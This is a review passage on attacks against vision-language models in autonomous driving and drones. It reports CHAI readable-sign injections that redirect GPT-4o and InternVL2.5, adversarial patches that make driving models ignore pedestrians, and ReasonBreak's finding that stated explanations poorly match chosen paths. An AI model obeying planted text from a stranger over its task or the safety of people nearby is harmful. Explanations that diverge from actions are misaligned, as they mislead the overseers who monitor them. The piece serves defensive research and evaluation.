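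FlowBench separates perception from prediction more directly. Liu and colleagues also showed the models the scene after the movement, so the models no longer had to imagine the result. On real pictures, this raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by only 3.1 percentage points. The model had been wrong about 10 percent of the time, so roughly 30 percent of its errors came from having to imagine the movement. Most of the others probably came from misreading the scene. In the simulated rooms, seeing the result did not help, and the researchers think the models had trouble judging distances in the pictures.

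The best current models therefore seem to err more often in perception than in reasoning, although some kinds of reasoning may be harder to improve by making models larger. General knowledge about roads helps a model little if it has miscounted the cones or misjudged a truck's direction.

### Readable signs that redirect a model

None of these benchmarks includes a scene that somebody has altered to mislead the model. Burbano and colleagues tested such scenes, using signs that anyone can read. Their attack, CHAI, puts a short text in the camera's view to make the model choose an action or answer that suits the attacker. An automated search selected the text and its colours. The attack was black-box, although the researchers assumed that the attacker knew the task and the developer's instructions to the model.

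The researchers attacked two models: GPT-4o, from OpenAI, and InternVL2.5, a smaller open model. In one task, a drone had to choose a safe roof for an emergency landing. In another, DriveLM had to decide what a car should do at a crossing with pedestrians on it. In the third, a drone had to find a particular police car. The highest attack success rates the paper reports are 72.8 percent for landing, 81.8 percent for driving and 95.5 percent for tracking the police car, although its detailed tracking results are slightly lower, at 92 to 92.5 percent.

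The researchers also tested the signs on pictures they had not used in the search. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

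InternVL2.5 made more mistakes than GPT-4o without a sign, but signs changed its answers less. In the driving task, the signs raised the rate of wrong answers by 18 percentage points for InternVL2.5 and by 80 for GPT-4o. Burbano and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to redirect on new pictures because it is better at recognising text. If so, this weakness could grow as models improve, though two models are too few to establish a trend. Zhao and colleagues found that the predicted limit on errors in reading text was close to zero for most kinds of scene, so larger models should read signs very well.

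The attack also worked outside simulation. The researchers put a small robotic vehicle behind another one, so that the right decision was to stop, and photographed the scene with the rear vehicle's camera. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly produced a command to go ahead in 4.3 percent of cases. This rose to 87.8 percent with a printed sign on the vehicle in front and 92.5 percent with a sign beside it. For InternVL2.5, the rate rose from 17.4 percent to 54.3 percent with the sign on the vehicle and 42.1 percent with the sign beside it.

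In a separate simulation, a drone had to land on one of two roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. It chose the clear roof every time until the researchers added a sign to the other roof. With the sign there, it landed among the debris in 92 percent of runs.

The model reads these signs correctly but gives them authority they don't have, so they are not adversarial examples in the usual sense. A human driver would not drive at pedestrians because a stranger was holding up a sign, just as they would ignore a speed limit printed on someone's shirt. Missing situational understanding explains this failure well, but the model's ability to use language is what made the attack possible. An ordinary sign classifier could not have followed the text, because it can only choose from a fixed list of road signs.

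In the robot test, GPT-4o's explanations included the vehicle in front and the possibility that moving forward would cause a collision. The model still recommended moving forward because the sign suggested that this was safe. This makes the failure more puzzling, because the explanations already contained the information needed to catch the error.

### A sign that worked after a change of colour

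In one driving scene, pedestrians were crossing and GPT-4o correctly output a command to stop, despite a sign meant to mislead it. When the researchers changed only the sign's colours, the model output a command to go.

If the model had responded only to what the text meant, the colours should not have mattered as long as the text was legible. The result suggests that its decision also depended on visual patterns that have little to do with meaning, as in older classifiers. However, a single example can't establish this. The same model can give different answers to the same picture and question, so part of the difference may have been chance.

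A larger comparison in the same paper supports the same conclusion. In the landing task, the researchers tried every shortlisted text in plain colours such as black and white, and these signs redirected GPT-4o in 25.5 percent of cases. The figure rose to 72.8 percent when the search chose both the text and the colours. Part of the increase may come from choosing a better text. Poor legibility is unlikely to explain the rest, because black on white is easy to read. In the other five combinations of task and model, the full search added only 5 to 18 percentage points.

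The text mattered more than the colours. When the researchers used a poorly chosen text and optimised only the colours, GPT-4o gave the wrong answer in 6.3 percent of landing cases and never in the tracking task. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also redirected the driving system. These texts look very different, so the model must have been responding at least partly to what they meant.

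Using colour can be reasonable, since real road signs have standard colours that help people recognise them as official. A sign in similar colours might seem more official to a model for the same reason. Researchers could test this by comparing official colours with equally legible colours that no road authority uses. If both worked equally well, the model would probably be responding to something people would consider irrelevant.

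### Patches against driving models

Computed patches can mislead these models without readable text. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) attacked the open driving models Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD. In a simulator, they showed patches on roadside advertising in two scenes, a crossing with a pedestrian and a highway with a concrete barrier.

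With the patches, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5 to 76 percent of frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3 percent normally. The longest run of bad recommendations averaged six to eight frames. Frames were half a second apart, so these errors lasted about three seconds or more. At 30 km/h, the speed in the crossing scene, a car covers 25 metres in three seconds. A filter that waits for several frames to agree would not have removed such errors.

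The patches also changed how the models described the scene. Dolphins mentioned a pedestrian in 92.3 percent of frames without the patch and 21.2 percent with it. Its descriptions were still fluent, but it could report a clear road while somebody was crossing. A person checking only whether the description made sense would have missed the error.

LeapVAD has a component that looks for critical objects, and it still mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2 percent of frames. But it recommended the unsafe action in 68.4 percent of frames in the same scene. These figures add up to more than 100, so the two must have overlapped in at least

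48.2 + 68.4 − 100 = 16.6 percent

of frames. In those frames, the model apparently mentioned the pedestrian and recommended accelerating anyway. The true overlap could be smaller, because the researchers searched the descriptions for words such as "pedestrian", and a statement that there were no pedestrians would also have counted.

The study measures the patches' effect against the models' normal error rate, not against the effect of a meaningless pattern of the same size. Some of the effect may therefore come from having any unusual picture beside the road, as it did in the tests of patches on vehicles seen from above.

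*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, tested whether patches computed for one of the three models also worked on the others. The patches kept 73 to 91 percent of their effect, and transfer was strongest between models whose vision components are based on CLIP. The attacks worked much better here than in the tests on four commercial cars, where nearly all failed. But those cars read printed signs outdoors, whereas these patches were tested only in the same two simulated scenes. Using different language models in different cars may offer little protection if their vision components are similar.

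In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) digitally added faint patches, covering about 1 percent of the picture, to 992 street scenes to make general-purpose models report a stop sign that wasn't there. They asked the models which object was most likely to affect the car's next decision. The patches worked in 40.3 percent of cases on GPT-4o, 26.1 percent on the later GPT-4.1 and 17.7 percent on o3, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Two earlier patch methods succeeded on GPT-4o less than 2 percent of the time.

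Reasoning might explain the falling rates, but so might vision components that work differently from CLIP's, because the researchers computed the patches on versions of CLIP. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning, which allows a fairer comparison. The attack succeeded in 14.5 percent of cases without extended reasoning and 12.3 percent with it, which suggests that the reasoning made little difference.

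These rates may also be hard to reproduce on a road. The patches changed each pixel value by at most 16 brightness steps, a change that may be too faint to survive printing. The researchers tested printed patches in ten real scenes and show an example that worked, but they don't give a success rate.

### Stated reasoning and the chosen path

A model that explains its decisions seems easier to check than one that outputs only a path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models output both a path and a short explanation, such as the need to slow down behind another vehicle. The explanation is useful for safety only if it matches the path.

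In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) found that models that reason about the scene in language often didn't resist corrupted text better. The researchers changed capital letters, scrambled words and added typing errors to the text input. This attack was digital and left the camera pictures unchanged, so the result doesn't show what a sticker or a sign would do. Across 195 recorded scenes, changes in the explanation were only weakly correlated with changes in the path. Sometimes the explanation changed a lot while the path stayed almost the same, and sometimes the reverse happened.

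When corrupted text substantially changed the explanations of the first Alpamayo model, 7.7 percent of its predicted paths led to a collision, slightly fewer than for the same scenes with clean text. When the corruption changed the path, the share rose by 5.8 percentage points to 15.6 percent. Somebody monitoring only the explanations would have raised many false alarms and missed some dangerous changes.

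The finding applies to corrupted inputs and may not hold in normal driving, but it limits what we can infer from comprehension benchmarks, which score a model's answers to questions. A model could correctly answer that a lane is closed and still output a path into it. Testers have to change the scene and measure the model's path to find out whether its comprehension guides the car.

### Defences and their costs

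The simplest defence against misleading signs is to remove all text from the picture before the model processes it. Burbano and colleagues point out that this would also stop a vehicle from reading signs it needs, such as one held up by a road worker. Another defence is to require proof of who issued an instruction. This could work for a smart speaker that obeys only members of a household, but on a public street anyone might have a good reason to warn a car, and few people could prove their identity to it.

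Guo, Jia and colleagues tested five other defences against their faint patches. Blurring the picture lowered the attack's success rate on GPT-4o only from 40.3 to 38.5 percent, while a program designed to find and remove patches lowered it to 16.8 percent. But a program that searches for strange patterns may miss a readable sign, because such signs look like many legitimate things on a street.

Cleaning up corrupted text is easier. Teymoorianfard and colleagues used fixed rules to correct spelling and remove stray characters, which cut the success rate of attacks on the first Alpamayo model's overall reasoning from 83.6 to 42.8 percent. These rules do not help against a correctly spelled sign that gives a bad instruction.

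Double masking, which covers parts of a picture in turn, could in principle prevent any one small sign from changing a model's decision. Burbano and colleagues mention this kind of defence as a possibility. However, it would also prevent a road worker's sign from changing the decision.

They conclude that the vehicle has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate, given its surroundings and its task. SafeDriveVLA attempts this by using a world model to predict what would happen if the car obeyed. Such a system needs testing with legitimate instructions as well as false ones. Testers could show the same sign held by a worker beside a closed lane and by a passer-by beside an open one, and score the two cases as a pair.

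Preventing some failures doesn't require such judgement. In the robot test, a simple rule against driving into anything solid would have prevented the collision, whatever was written on the sign. The same rule wouldn't help a drone that follows the wrong car, because that movement isn't physically dangerous. Simple limits on movement can protect a vehicle from some bad advice, but they can't ensure that it is doing the right task.

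### Whether vehicles on the road use these models

None of these studies attacked a vehicle in commercial service. Burbano and colleagues chose general-purpose models because some commercial drone controllers let their owners use them. NVIDIA has openly released the Alpamayo models for companies developing autonomous vehicles. But manufacturers usually don't disclose which models their vehicles use, as Fernandez and colleagues note in their study of transfer. So it is unclear how many cars on the road use a language-based model that influences their movements.

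The effect of a model's error depends on its role in the vehicle. If the model only answers passengers' questions, a misleading sign can cause a wrong answer but can't affect the driving. If it sends suggestions to a separate planner, the planner may reject the bad ones. A vision-language-action model outputs the path directly, so an error can reach the steering unless another component stops it.

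The attack results also come mostly from models several generations old. GPT-6 Astra understands scenes much better than GPT-4o did, but none of these studies tested it with a misleading sign. It may be better at recognising that a stranger's sign has no authority over traffic. However, it also reads text more reliably, which could make it easier to redirect. Better reading may be part of why GPT-4o was easier to redirect than the weaker model.
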